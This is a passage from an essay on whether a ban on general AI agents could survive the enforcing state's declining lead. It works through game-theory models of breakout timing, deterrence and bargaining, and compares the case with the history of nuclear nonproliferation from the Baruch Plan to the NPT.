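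The belief has to concern a government's own project. Many governments could agree that a general agent would be dangerous in somebody else's hands, but that would support a race as readily as a ban. On the illustrative figures, a government that put the risk from its own system at 5 per cent would gain by breaking out even if it was certain that no rival would. Aguirre's proposal, in which Washington and Beijing each first decide that they do not want superintelligence, therefore has a firmer basis than a ban that either imposed on the other.

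Beliefs about the danger can change over the decades the ban has to hold. If researchers learned to control general agents, governments would be right to lower their estimates of the danger, and the case for the ban would weaken. But governments might also lower their estimates simply because nothing had gone wrong, since a working ban would prevent the accidents that could show them the danger remained.

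## Formal models: when a restricted state complies, waits or breaks out

Enforcement would probably weaken over years rather than disappear overnight, and a government that wanted a general agent would have to decide when the risk of being stopped had fallen far enough to build one. Game theorists have studied similar decisions in price wars, treaties and nuclear weapons programmes. That work was not about AI, so a simpler model of an AI ban is a useful starting point.

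### A worked example

The following model is an illustration with made-up numbers, not a finding from the literature. A state that breaks out successfully gains *G*, which already allows for any accident its government fears. If the enforcer stops the project, the state loses *C*, which covers the wasted effort and the punishment. Either way, it forfeits *B*, the value of being a member in good standing, such as access to the best narrow tools. Here *p* is the chance that the enforcer stops the attempt, rather than the chance of a disaster, as it was earlier.

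The state can expect (1 − *p*)*G* − *pC* from a breakout. It does better to comply if that is no more than *B*, which means that

*p* ≥ (*G* − *B*)/(*G* + *C*).

Let *G* be 100 and *C* be 300, so that a state loses three times as much if it is stopped as it gains if it succeeds. To deter a breakout, the enforcer needs at least a 25 per cent chance of stopping it if membership is worth nothing, but only 15 per cent if membership is worth 40.

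As the enforcer's lead erodes, its chance of stopping a breakout falls. Suppose that chance starts at 90 per cent and halves every three years, a placeholder rate that would have to be measured. A breakout then becomes worthwhile after about 5.5 years if *B* is zero and after about 7.8 years if *B* is 40. Raising the initial chance to 99 per cent delays that point by only five months, whereas halving the chance every six years instead of three doubles the wait.

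The state may gain more by waiting after a breakout first becomes worthwhile. With *B* at zero, it can expect a gain of 10 in year 6 but about 72 in year 11, because the enforcer has become weaker. The government values later gains less than early ones. If each year's delay reduces a gain's value by 10 per cent, the best time to break out is about year 11. The state therefore complies for about five years after a breakout becomes worthwhile. Inspectors would find no violations in those years, and the enforcer might conclude that the ban had become established.

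Patience helps states cooperate in Keohane's repeated game, but in this model it only makes them wait longer before breaking out. A government that discounts the future by 30 per cent a year would break out at about year 8, and one that discounts it by 5 per cent would do so at about year 13.

| Case (*B* = 0 unless stated) | Chance of being stopped that deters a breakout | Year in which breakout begins to pay | Most profitable year |
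|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 25% | 5.5 | 10.6 |
| Membership worth 40 | 15% | 7.8 | 12.8 |
| Loss if stopped three times as large (*C* = 900) | 10% | 9.5 | 14.5 |
| 10% chance each year that a rival finishes first | 25% | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 20% chance each year that a rival finishes first | 25% | 5.5 | 7.8 |

The last two rows assume that a state gains nothing if a rival beats it. The risk of being beaten makes the state move sooner, as greater impatience would. Two waiting states would also push each other to move earlier, since an earlier date for one raises the other's risk of coming second.

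A state may suffer a loss if a rival succeeds first. Suppose that loss is *H* = 100, and the government thinks a rival has an even chance of succeeding unless the state's own breakout does. To deter a breakout, the enforcer then needs a 33 per cent chance of stopping it, up from 25 per cent, and its chance falls below that level after 4.3 years.

### What would make compliance last

Tripling the punishment in this example extends compliance by four years. It cannot make compliance permanent, because the chance of suffering the punishment keeps shrinking towards zero. Permanent compliance requires either that *p* stop falling or that membership be worth as much as a successful breakout.

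Shared enforcement could keep *p*, the chance of being stopped, from falling below a minimum level. If other states' inspectors and sanctions kept it at 30 per cent after the original enforcer had fallen behind, the state in the basic case would never gain by breaking out. A minimum of 20 per cent would be too low in the basic case, but enough if membership were worth 40. Four states that each had an independent 10 per cent chance of stopping a project would together have a 34 per cent chance. In practice the chances would not be independent, because one country's inspectors may well miss the same hidden sites as another's.

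The floor also has to be higher when a government fears losing the race to a rival. A government that sees an even chance of losing needs to face a 33 per cent chance, so 30 per cent is too low. Shared inspections would have to reassure governments about each other as well as deter them.

Reaching the floor for *p* requires stopping projects as well as detecting them. If inspectors found nine projects in ten but member states could stop only a quarter of those, *p* would be about 0.23, slightly below the floor in the basic case.

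The alternative is to make *B* at least as large as *G*. The state would then comply even if nobody could stop it. This is demanding, because membership would have to be worth as much as a general agent, and the other members would have to be able to withdraw its benefits.

### Unravelling from a known end date

So far the enforcer stops violations whenever it can. But a raid on a rival's data centre costs money and could start a war, so the enforcer may sometimes prefer to tolerate a violation. It might still act to deter future violators, but only if it expects any.

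*The chain store paradox*, by the economist Reinhard Selten (1978), showed that this kind of deterrence can collapse completely. A chain store has branches in several towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. The store does best if the competitor stays away, but once the shop has opened, sharing the market costs less than a price war. The store might still start a price war to deter competitors in other towns.

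In the last town, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it would share the market rather than start a price war. The competitor there expects this and opens a shop. A price war in the second-last town would therefore be pointless, since the last competitor will open whatever happens. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so the store never deters anyone. Game theorists call this *unravelling*. It also affects Keohane's two players if they know which round will be their last. Both will cheat in that round, so neither has anything to lose by cheating in the one before.

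A known end date could undermine enforcement of an AI ban from the first year, but only if the enforcer would lose more than it gained from each raid considered by itself. An enforcer that expected a finished general agent to be catastrophic would stop the last project even with no one left to deter, so enforcement would not unravel backwards from the end date. Unravelling is a greater danger for small violations, such as a training run slightly over the legal limit, which the enforcer would punish mainly to set an example.

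Selten called the argument a paradox because he did not expect even well-informed players to behave as it implies. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, explained why players might not, by adding a small chance that the store enjoys price wars. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight early on, because giving way even once would prove that it is ordinary, and every later competitor would open a shop.

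Even a small chance that the store likes fighting can deter competitors. Suppose a competitor gains as much from opening unopposed as it loses in a price war. If competitors think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store likes fighting, they stay away until only about ten towns are left. In general, with *n* towns to go, a competitor stays away if it thinks the chance that the store likes fighting is above *b*ⁿ, where *b* is the chance of a price war at which opening breaks even.

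That break-even chance corresponds to the threshold in the worked example. With a threshold of 25 per cent, the one-in-a-thousand suspicion would deter everyone until the last four challenges. If the prize were nine times the possible loss, *b* would be 90 per cent, and deterrence would fail with about 65 challenges left. A reputation for toughness therefore deters least when the prize is largest, which is a problem if governments expect a general agent to be very valuable.

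A reputation can hide an enforcer's reluctance to act, but it is less useful for hiding an inability to act from rivals who can measure how far the enforcer's tools have fallen behind. It also doesn't deter challenges in the final rounds. The chain store can survive losing the last few towns, but one successful breakout might end an AI ban.

Kreps and Wilson also considered a competitor that may be the kind that never gives up. Both sides then have reputations to protect, and they may keep fighting at a loss, each hoping the other will give in. An enforcer and a large rival could end up in a similar contest, with the enforcer sabotaging laboratories and the rival rebuilding them.

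The political scientist James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives little weight to last-round effects because small changes to a game can remove them. They may disappear if the players do not all know when the last round is, and governments would rarely know exactly when an enforcer's secret tools would stop working. But a restricted state could still choose to wait. In the worked example, it waits because its chances are improving, and it could do the same with only a rough idea of how fast.

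### When the ending can be good or bad

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, gave a different reason why a known end date need not ruin cooperation. They proved that if a game is long enough, players can do almost as well as full cooperation would allow. The main condition is that a single round has more than one stable outcome, with each player preferring some of those outcomes to others. Players can then reserve the better outcomes for those who have cooperated.

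The stag hunt meets this condition, because the hunters may settle on all staying or on all leaving. The Prisoners' Dilemma does not, because a single round has only one stable outcome, in which both cheat. So it matters here too how dangerous governments think general agents are. If they fear such systems enough to want a ban whenever others keep it, either a shared ban or an open race could follow the enforcer's decline, and the prospect of losing the shared ban could keep them compliant until then. If each would rather build a general agent whatever the others do, only the race is stable, and no better outcome can be withheld to punish earlier cheating.

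A declining lead is also more like a game that becomes steadily less likely to continue than one with a fixed end date. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) gives an example in which the chance of another round falls towards one half but never below it. Each player gets 2 per round if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gains *x*, and the partner loses 3.

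In the late rounds, future cooperation is worth just over 2, so a player who keeps cooperating can expect just over 4 in all. If *x* is 5, a player does better by cheating in those rounds, so cooperation collapses there and then all the way back to the beginning. If *x* is 4, cooperation can survive, provided that the decline is slow enough. The game weakens in the same way in both cases. The outcome depends on whether cooperation at the game's lowest point is still worth more than cheating, just as a floor of 30 per cent is high enough in the basic example but 20 per cent is not.

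Douglas Bernheim and Aniruddha Dasgupta showed, as Benoît and Krishna report, that some cooperation can survive even when the chance of the game continuing falls to zero, if the fall is not too fast and players can adjust how much they cooperate by small amounts. Cooperation cannot survive such a fall if players have only a few possible actions and there is a single stable outcome. Governments could adjust computing limits gradually, but building a general agent is closer to an all-or-nothing choice.

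### A long future makes bargaining harder

Governments have to agree on a ban before they can enforce it. Fearon's main argument is that these two tasks conflict. States that care a great deal about the future are less tempted to break an agreement, but they also bargain harder over its terms because they expect to live with the result for longer.

In his model, two states first hold out for one of two possible agreements and then play a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma under whichever they choose. A state keeps the agreement if

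*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*)/(*a* − *z*)],

where *r* is its discount rate, Δ the time others need to detect and answer a violation, *a* its yearly gain from undetected cheating, *c* its yearly loss once cooperation has broken down, and *z* its yearly benefit from the agreement. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, *a* = 3, *c* = 1 and *z* = 0.5, the agreement survives if others can respond within 4.7 years. If cheating is worth 10 a year, they have to respond within 1.5.

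An unequal agreement needs faster detection because the state with the worse terms has less to lose. If *z* drops to 0.1 in the first example, the permitted delay shrinks from 4.7 years to 3.2. A state will accept poor terms if a breakdown would hurt it badly, but it has less reason to fear one as it catches up. A ban that reserved the best tools for the enforcer would be unequal in this way, so the enforcer might have to offer better terms as its lead shrank.

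The bargaining itself can take years. In a version of Fearon's model where each state is unsure how much the other suffers from the lack of an agreement, the expected delay is about 1.08/*r*, where *r* is the discount rate. That is roughly 11 years at a rate of 10 per cent and 22 years at 5 per cent. The model allows only two possible agreements, and Fearon concedes that letting the states split the difference could shorten the delay. But after 11 years of talks, an enforcer whose lead was eroding as fast as in the worked example would have only a 7 per cent chance of stopping a breakout. An enforcer that held out for the best terms might therefore get them too late to enforce them.

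A temporary agreement should be easier to reach than a permanent one, since less depends on its terms. That favours a restriction lasting roughly a couple of decades, like Tegmark's, over a permanent ban, but everyone would also know when it ends and could wait until then.

Fearon adds that states have no reason to bargain seriously over an agreement they do not expect anyone to enforce. They may sign something vague, discuss how to make monitoring possible, or not negotiate at all. If governments expected an AI enforcer to decline with nothing to replace it, the treaty would probably be weak from the start, and no state would need to wait for the enforcer's decline to escape its limits.

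### Why a declining enforcer might attack first

The enforcer can also foresee its decline. A rival might offer to keep the ban after catching up if the enforcer leaves it alone now. But *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides know this guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. It may lead the declining state to start a *preventive war*, meaning a war to stop a rival from becoming stronger, even though both sides would prefer a lasting agreement.

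Fearon set out this logic in a 1995 article on why rational governments fight wars that harm both sides. Robert Powell later argued that large, rapid shifts in power cause the problem. To see why speed matters, suppose two states are dividing something that yields 1 unit a year, and each discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, so the whole stream is worth 10 units. If they fight, the winner takes the whole stream and each side loses 1 unit to the fighting. The stronger state has a 70 per cent chance of winning today, so it can expect 6 units from attacking.

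Suppose the stronger state's chance of winning will drop to 30 per cent next year. Its rival could then expect 6 from a war, so it would leave the stronger state no more than 4, which is worth 3.6 today. Even if the rival also gave up this year's entire unit, the stronger state would have only 4.6, so it attacks. But if the same decline is spread over ten years, at 4 percentage points a year, the rival can offer the stronger state enough each year to make peace worthwhile.

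Patience makes the sudden case more dangerous. If both states valued each year half as much as the one before, and each still lost a tenth of the prize in a war, the stronger one would do better to take this year's unit and accept its decline than to fight. Tingley tested this idea in laboratory bargaining games and found that players reached wasteful outcomes more often when they were more likely to meet again.

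For an AI enforcer, losing its lead slowly would therefore be less dangerous than losing it suddenly, for example through the theft of its best tools. The commitment problem could also lead the enforcer to attack a state that had broken no rule. If a rival's legal narrow tools threatened to end the enforcer's dominance, it would have a reason to destroy them before the rival considered a breakout.

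Competition among the restricted states adds to the danger. In a study of how new weapons spread, Bas and Coe find that when neither side has a weapon yet, war is more likely if one is expected to get it first, or if both fear that war will break out as soon as either has it. They illustrate the model with the Musket Wars in New Zealand and the end of the American nuclear monopoly. Two states waiting out an AI ban might therefore fight each other while the enforcer was still monitoring both.

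### Hidden projects and mistaken attacks

Economic growth seldom causes the sudden shifts in power that matter most. Japan and West Germany grew quickly compared with the United States in the 1980s, but neither chose to build a powerful military or nuclear weapons. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) therefore treats a power shift as something a government decides to bring about. If others can see that decision perfectly, peace prevails, because the threat of a preventive war deters the government from investing in military power. If they cannot, the government may hope to finish arming in secret, and its opponent may attack without conclusive evidence.

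Their online appendix shows that the problem does not arise when arming costs at least as much as the discounted improvement in what a state could expect from a war, because no state then wants to arm. For AI, this condition would become harder to meet as general agents became cheaper to build.

Otherwise both states act unpredictably. If the rising state never built, the declining state would never attack, which would make building attractive, according to a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva. The declining state therefore sometimes attacks a country that is building nothing. Debs and Monteiro see the Iraq War in these terms.

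The stakes of an AI ban could make mistaken raids common. Suppose the enforcer would lose 50 from a raid and 500 from a successful breakout. It would then raid on any suspicion stronger than one in ten, and nine in ten raids made at that threshold would hit innocent states.

Mistaken raids also reduce the reward for obeying. If a complying state in the worked example has a 10 per cent chance of suffering the punishment anyway, the enforcer needs a 32.5 per cent chance of stopping a real breakout, because the state compares the risk of cheating with the risk it already runs. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, makes the same point about sanctions. A government that expects sanctions to continue whatever it does has little reason to change course, however much they hurt.

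Shared inspections could help by letting states prove their innocence. But the peaceful result in Debs and Monteiro's model depends on both openness and a credible threat. If the enforcer could see every project but could no longer stop them, a government could build a general agent openly.

### Paying a state not to build

A declining enforcer could also offer concessions. Spaniel, a political scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, analysed when such offers stop a country from building nuclear weapons (Spaniel 2019). The declining state doesn't need to offer concessions if the country fears a preventive war or if weapons would cost the country too much. Otherwise, the declining state immediately offers concessions that match the value of the weapons programme, and the country accepts.

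The country has no reason to take the concessions and build anyway if they already give it what the weapons would win, without the expense. The declining state keeps making concessions because the country would start building if the concessions stopped. Game Theory 101's *How do negotiations convince states to give up nuclear weapons programs?*, which summarises the argument, concludes that any explanation of why a country builds nuclear weapons must show why the two sides failed to strike a bargain.

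In the worked example, the benefit needed to make compliance as good as an immediate breakout rises from 10 in year 6 to 43 in year 8, 72 in year 11 and 89 in year 15. It approaches the full value of a general agent as the enforcer's chance of stopping a breakout disappears. More states would also qualify for the benefit as the technology became cheaper.

*Give peace a (second) chance* (Bas and Coe, 2018) finds that agreements to stop a nuclear programme are most likely when the programme is rudimentary or when others believe it is close to success. Early agreements rely on sanctions for enforcement, while late ones are more generous and rely on the threat of immediate war. A state that expects a generous late offer may therefore refuse an early one and continue its programme to get the better terms. Bas and Coe's evidence from past nuclear negotiations supports the model.

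A state might also wait without ever intending to build a general agent, aiming only to get close enough that others would offer concessions to stop it. Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes governments that bargain this way with the ability to make nuclear weapons. They threaten to build the weapons but give assurances that they will stop if others meet their demands. Under an AI ban, governments could do the same with large data centres and skilled engineers, which they could legally keep.

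Penalties also work better before a project begins. Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* argues that since the late 1970s American sanctions have deterred countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes but have not halted programmes already under way. The countries most vulnerable to sanctions never start, so observers see only the cases where sanctions were least likely to work. If AI followed this pattern, the prospect of losing *B* would deter the states that depended most on membership, but a state that had already begun a secret project would be hard to win back.

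### When the enforcer would strike and when it would bargain

Together, these models suggest that a declining enforcer is most likely to strike early when it expects to lose its lead suddenly, cannot see what its rival is doing, and believes that a strike would bring it few losses and have a lasting effect. David Lake, responding to Debs and Monteiro on Duck of Minerva, emphasizes the delay between a military investment and its results, because that is when a preventive attack is possible. For AI, the corresponding delay is breakout time. A long breakout time lets the enforcer gather evidence and negotiate before deciding whether to strike, whereas if breakout took only weeks, it would have to act on suspicion.

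The enforcer is more likely to bargain when its lead is shrinking slowly, inspectors can see what others are building, and war would be very costly. It also needs something to offer that it can withdraw later. Continued access to its narrow tools would work better than a single payment, as long as the restricted state could not match them.

The enforcer's options also depend on the target. The threat of a raid might be enough to make a small state comply without concessions. The enforcer could hardly attack a nuclear power's data centres on suspicion, so it would have to offer concessions or tolerate the project. It could therefore end up imposing the ban on weak countries while bargaining with strong ones, and weak countries would learn that coming close to building a general agent brings better treatment.

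An enforcer can revisit its decision over time. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a state watching another's nuclear programme. It finds that, without an agreement, the observer attacks only when success seems imminent. Better monitoring, or measures that delay the programme, may therefore encourage proliferation, possibly because an observer that is confident of seeing the final stage will tolerate the earlier ones. An observer that underestimates how close a nuclear programme is to success ends up facing a new nuclear power, while the same mistake with a general agent could end the ban.

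### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players, or one strong player facing others in turn, but an AI enforcer might face several violators at once. If it could stop only two projects at a time and eight states broke out together, each would face at most a one-in-four chance of being stopped, however good the enforcer's tools were. States might then rush to break out because they expect others to, as depositors rush to withdraw their money in a bank run. The first public breakout could set off the rest years before any of them had planned to move.

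States that enforce a restriction together can also coerce only a limited number of others. Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the superpowers had to work together to force some states to give up nuclear weapons, and could sustain this only because most states complied voluntarily.

The models also leave out the players' uncertainty about their own positions. A government would have to estimate *G*, and it might badly misjudge its chance of being caught. Optimistic engineers could persuade a president to break out in year 3, when waiting would be better, and a country that overestimated the enforcer's powers could keep complying long after those powers had gone. The enforcer would therefore gain from hiding its weaknesses, although secrecy would make it harder to share enforcement with others.

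The worked example also treats the state as a single decision maker that keeps the same plan for 11 years, but in many countries two or three governments would hold office in that time. A leader who expected to lose the next election might not care about the best date a decade away, and a successor might know nothing of the plan or reject it. A later government might also want a general agent even if its predecessors had sincerely promised to comply.

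## The nuclear nonproliferation regime as the closest case

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Its leaders knew that other countries would eventually build them, and while still ahead they proposed worldwide rules to prevent this, which the Soviet Union rejected. Two decades later, when at least five states had nuclear weapons, governments agreed on a treaty against their spread that is still in force. Its history shows how a restriction on a powerful technology has fared as the balance of power changed.

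### The American monopoly

Some officials foresaw the end of the American nuclear monopoly before it began. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior managers of American wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. They recommended a free exchange of scientific information and inspections by an international organisation. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the proposals that followed and looks for lessons that might apply to AI.

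The most detailed proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, came from a group of experts that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb, because they did not think inspections would be enough. The authority would spread these plants among several countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the agreement collapsed.

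Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, made it harder for Moscow to accept. The Baruch Plan removed the Security Council veto in nuclear matters and threatened violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. It began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up its bombs only in the final stage. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could learn Soviet secrets and then abandon the process with little to lose. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue.

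Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would outlaw nuclear weapons, destroy them within three months, and only then discuss how to check compliance. Each government was asking the other to give up its advantage first. In December, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which the others took as a veto.

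According to the Carnegie Endowment, Stalin would not accept a plan that might preserve the American advantage even briefly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and quotes Gromyko, who was certain forty years later that Stalin would not have given up building one. Soviet officials also had reason to fear that inspectors would find targets for an American attack, and one of their scientific advisers expected any international authority to be American in practice.

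Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a fairer plan would have succeeded. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Shared inspections of AI projects could run into the same problem, since a government that lets foreigners into its data centres also shows them what to sabotage.

The United States had the bomb but could not stop a Soviet programme without going to war, so Stalin did not need to wait out the American lead by pretending to comply. Several American generals favoured using force before the monopoly ended, and so, for a time, did the philosopher Bertrand Russell. The government held back, partly because the public was tired of war. The American arsenal was also much smaller than its planners believed. One war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 atomic bombs when the country had about seven. We can therefore learn little from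 the monopoly about a ban that an enforcer can enforce at the start, but it does suggest that a strong rival will reject unequal rules if it expects to catch up soon.

### How long the monopoly lasted

American intelligence badly overestimated how long the American nuclear monopoly would last. Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* reproduces a forecast, in use by July 1948, in which analysts thought a Soviet bomb was most likely by mid-1953 and only "remotely possible" by mid-1950. The monopoly lasted 14 more months instead of the roughly five years they expected. A CIA history notes that the forecast last appeared on August 24, 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. According to the National Security Archive, some analysts were still giving the 1953 date after the test, three days before President Truman announced it.

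Bush and Conant had come much closer in 1944. The later analysts assumed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and could not work on many parts of a bomb at once. General Leslie Groves, who had led the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. But Groves had supported publishing an official account of how the United States built the bomb, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. The physicist Klaus Fuchs spied for the Soviet Union and gave it further information.

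These errors affected policy as well as intelligence. Zaidi and Dafoe find that most American policymakers looked no more than about a decade ahead and worried too little about an arms race because many were sure the US would win it. An AI enforcer that overestimated its lead could make the same mistake and delay sharing enforcement until it had little left to offer in return.

### A treaty made after the monopoly had gone

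Britain tested a nuclear weapon in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Ireland had led calls for a treaty against further spread since the 1950s. In *The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons (2021) writes that the superpowers took longer to see the need, that they began drafting a treaty in the mid-1960s, and that China's test made them more worried.

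The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to help others get the bomb, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy.

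The treaty therefore never depended on one state having a monopoly on nuclear weapons. By 1968 neither superpower could have disarmed the other, but both wanted to stop other states from acquiring these weapons. The treaty's early history shows that rivals can create a restriction together when neither dominates, but not whether a restriction that one state imposed would survive that state's decline.

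The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a possible end date, because its members had agreed to meet after 25 years to decide whether to extend it. If governments behaved like the players in Selten's chain-store game, the approach of 1995 should have weakened the treaty. Instead, the members extended it indefinitely.

The treaty's extension in 1995 also didn't test whether the regime could survive American decline, because the Soviet Union had collapsed and the United States was stronger than ever. *A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) argues that American dominance made the extension possible. Most governments wanted to make it conditional on progress towards disarmament. The United States got it without conditions, partly by pressing governments one at a time and dividing its opponents. Reluctant states could no longer threaten to move closer to the other superpower,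 as they could during the Cold War.

Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland also dispute that the United States acted for the good of the world. Its adversaries' nuclear weapons were the main limit on its power, so it had a selfish reason to prevent their spread. If Washington had only wanted to strengthen the treaty, they argue, it could have accepted the majority's terms. An AI enforcer might have a similar motive to keep others from building general agents, but that motive would weaken if the enforcer had already lost its dominance.

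Another wrong forecast came at the end of the Cold War, when prominent scholars, including Mearsheimer, expected many more countries to acquire nuclear weapons. Some doubted that the Nonproliferation Treaty would survive, but most governments embraced it.

### Nine nuclear-armed states

President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that, unless governments prevented it, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have joined the five that the treaty recognises. South Africa also built nuclear weapons but gave them up.

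Whether this counts as success depends on the comparison. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), Gibbons argued that the treaty had succeeded. *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024) collects four scholars' reviews of the book and her reply. One reviewer, Tom Sauer, suspects that Kennedy exaggerated for political reasons and prefers to count weapons states. Five or six existed before the treaty and four or five more have appeared since, so he argues that if each new one is a problem, the regime has failed. Gibbons answers that more than 30 states pursued nuclear weapons in some way and only nine have them now. She also cites statistical studies that credit the treaty with reducing the spread.

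Gibbons has the better argument about nuclear weapons, because the count before the treaty does not show how many states would have built them without it. But Sauer's standard is closer to right for an AI ban, which might not survive a single violation.

### How much depended on American effort

Gibbons credits sustained American effort for most of the regime's growth. The United States used ordinary diplomacy, personal appeals from its leaders, rewards such as help with nuclear energy, and threats. It had to work hardest on countries with weak ties to the American-led order. *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony* (Shaw 2022) summarises Gibbons's case studies. The first set covers how Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba came to join the treaty. The second covers the campaign to extend the treaty in 1995, with South Africa in place of Cuba. The last covers the Additional Protocol, a 1997 agreement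 that gives inspectors wider access. Japan and Indonesia accepted it, while Egypt still refuses.

Sauer counts 11 cases and agrees that the United States got its way in seven. It failed in three, when Indonesia and Egypt resisted it in 1995 and when Egypt resisted again over the protocol. He disputes the remaining case, Cuba, which announced in 2002 that it would join the treaty. A few months earlier, an American official had accused Cuba of having biological weapons, while the United States was threatening Iraq over similar accusations. Gibbons thinks Cuba feared an attack. Sauer replies that it was also short of energy and interested in nuclear power. Gibbons points out that Cuba gave up an exemption from inspections and held civil defence drills in the following months, which suggests it was afraid.

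Nicholas Miller, another reviewer in Craig and colleagues' roundtable, thinks Gibbons understates coercion. The United States and Canada hinted to Japan, a close ally, that it might lose nuclear supplies if it did not ratify the treaty. Gibbons largely accepts this, and now suspects that the United States coerces its friends in private and its adversaries in public.

Private threats depend on the coercing state having something valuable to withhold, which matters if that state is declining. American influence rested on markets, military protection and nuclear technology as well as on nuclear weapons, so it lasted long after the US monopoly on those weapons ended. An AI enforcer whose only advantage was in narrow tools would have less left to withhold once it lost that advantage.

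Miller also questions whether the regime weakens when the United States neglects it. Richard Nixon cared little about nonproliferation, and Ronald Reagan gave Pakistan's weapons programme less attention than the war in Afghanistan, but Miller sees little evidence that other countries then took the rules less seriously. Gibbons replies that Japan and Indonesia might have ratified the treaty sooner if Nixon had pressed them; Indonesia waited until 1979. This suggests that neglect slowed the regime's growth without causing it to collapse. A lasting loss of American power could do more harm than a few years of neglect.

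The enforcer also made exceptions. According to the historian Avner Cohen, Nixon agreed in 1969 to stop pressing Israel to sign the treaty as long as Israel didn't test a weapon or announce that it had one. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said that in the 1970s the CIA asked the Netherlands not to act against Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who stole uranium-enrichment secrets there. Khan later helped build Pakistan's bomb and sold the technology to other countries. The enforcer of an AI regime would face the same temptation to tolerate a useful ally's project.

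Michal Onderco, a third reviewer, argues that the United States would have struggled to win the 1995 extension without the European Union, and that many poorer countries also shaped the regime. He adds that the regime may seem to need a leader only because it has always had one. Gibbons accepts that other countries mattered, but says the regime needs some powerful backer, not necessarily the United States, to recruit members, adapt the rules and enforce them.

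That backer needs political agreement at home as well as power. Bell (2023) argues that consensus between the American parties made US nuclear promises credible over many years. Without it, a country that gives up a weapons programme in return for rewards has to worry that the next president will cancel them. An AI enforcer that was losing its technological lead would depend more on such promises than a dominant one, so reversing its policy after an election would harm it more.

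### Two superpowers against everyone else

Coe and Vaynman attribute the regime to collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union, which acted somewhat like two companies running a cartel. The early spread of nuclear weapons had disrupted both superpowers' alliances. France, for example, became more independent of the United States, and China broke with the Soviet Union. Each superpower therefore wanted to stop its own allies from building bombs, but did not want to take on that burden while the other let its allies go ahead. By acting together, they could share the burden without either exploiting the other.

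Coe and Vaynman support this with documents from the treaty's negotiation and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. Gibbons recounts an example of superpower cooperation from the late 1970s. The Soviet Union detected preparations for a nuclear test in the South African desert and told the Americans, who had influence over South Africa and pressed it to stop.

Collusion also changed what smaller states expected of each other. The historian Hal Brands, in his response in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), stresses that a state is more willing to do without nuclear weapons if it trusts the great powers to stop its neighbours as well. In the earlier model of an AI ban, this trust would lower *q*, a government's estimate of the chance that a rival breaks out.

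Other historians think the theory leaves out too much. Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to the Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany, and to each superpower's ability by then to destroy the other, which forced them to stabilise Europe. Miller thinks Gibbons shows that Washington usually took the lead. The Soviet Union did not always get its own allies to join either. Foreign minister Gromyko told the Americans that Cuba's membership had nothing to do with Moscow.

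For an AI ban, collusion is in one way the most encouraging explanation, because the Cold War rivals managed it without trusting each other and without either being dominant. Tegmark imagines China and the United States doing much the same. But the superpowers used the NPT to restrain third countries, not each other's weapons programmes, and both went on building warheads by the thousand. An AI ban would need China and the United States to restrain each other as well.

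### Interests, alliances and norms

Many states may have had little wish for nuclear weapons, or may have had good reasons of their own to avoid them. In 1962 the United Nations asked governments without nuclear weapons why they might join a treaty against such weapons. Gibbons reports that reciprocity was a driving force, with each government willing to forgo the bomb if its neighbours did. That reason does not depend on any enforcer's technological lead, although somebody still has to check that the neighbours comply.

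American alliances reassured other countries that they did not need their own nuclear weapons. Brands wonders how much of this reassurance came from the formal promise to defend countries such as West Germany and South Korea, and how much from the American troops stationed there. Either way, it depended on American power. S. M. Amadae, the fourth reviewer in the roundtable, argues that countries which renounce the bomb need firm security guarantees, which the United States has not offered to all of them.

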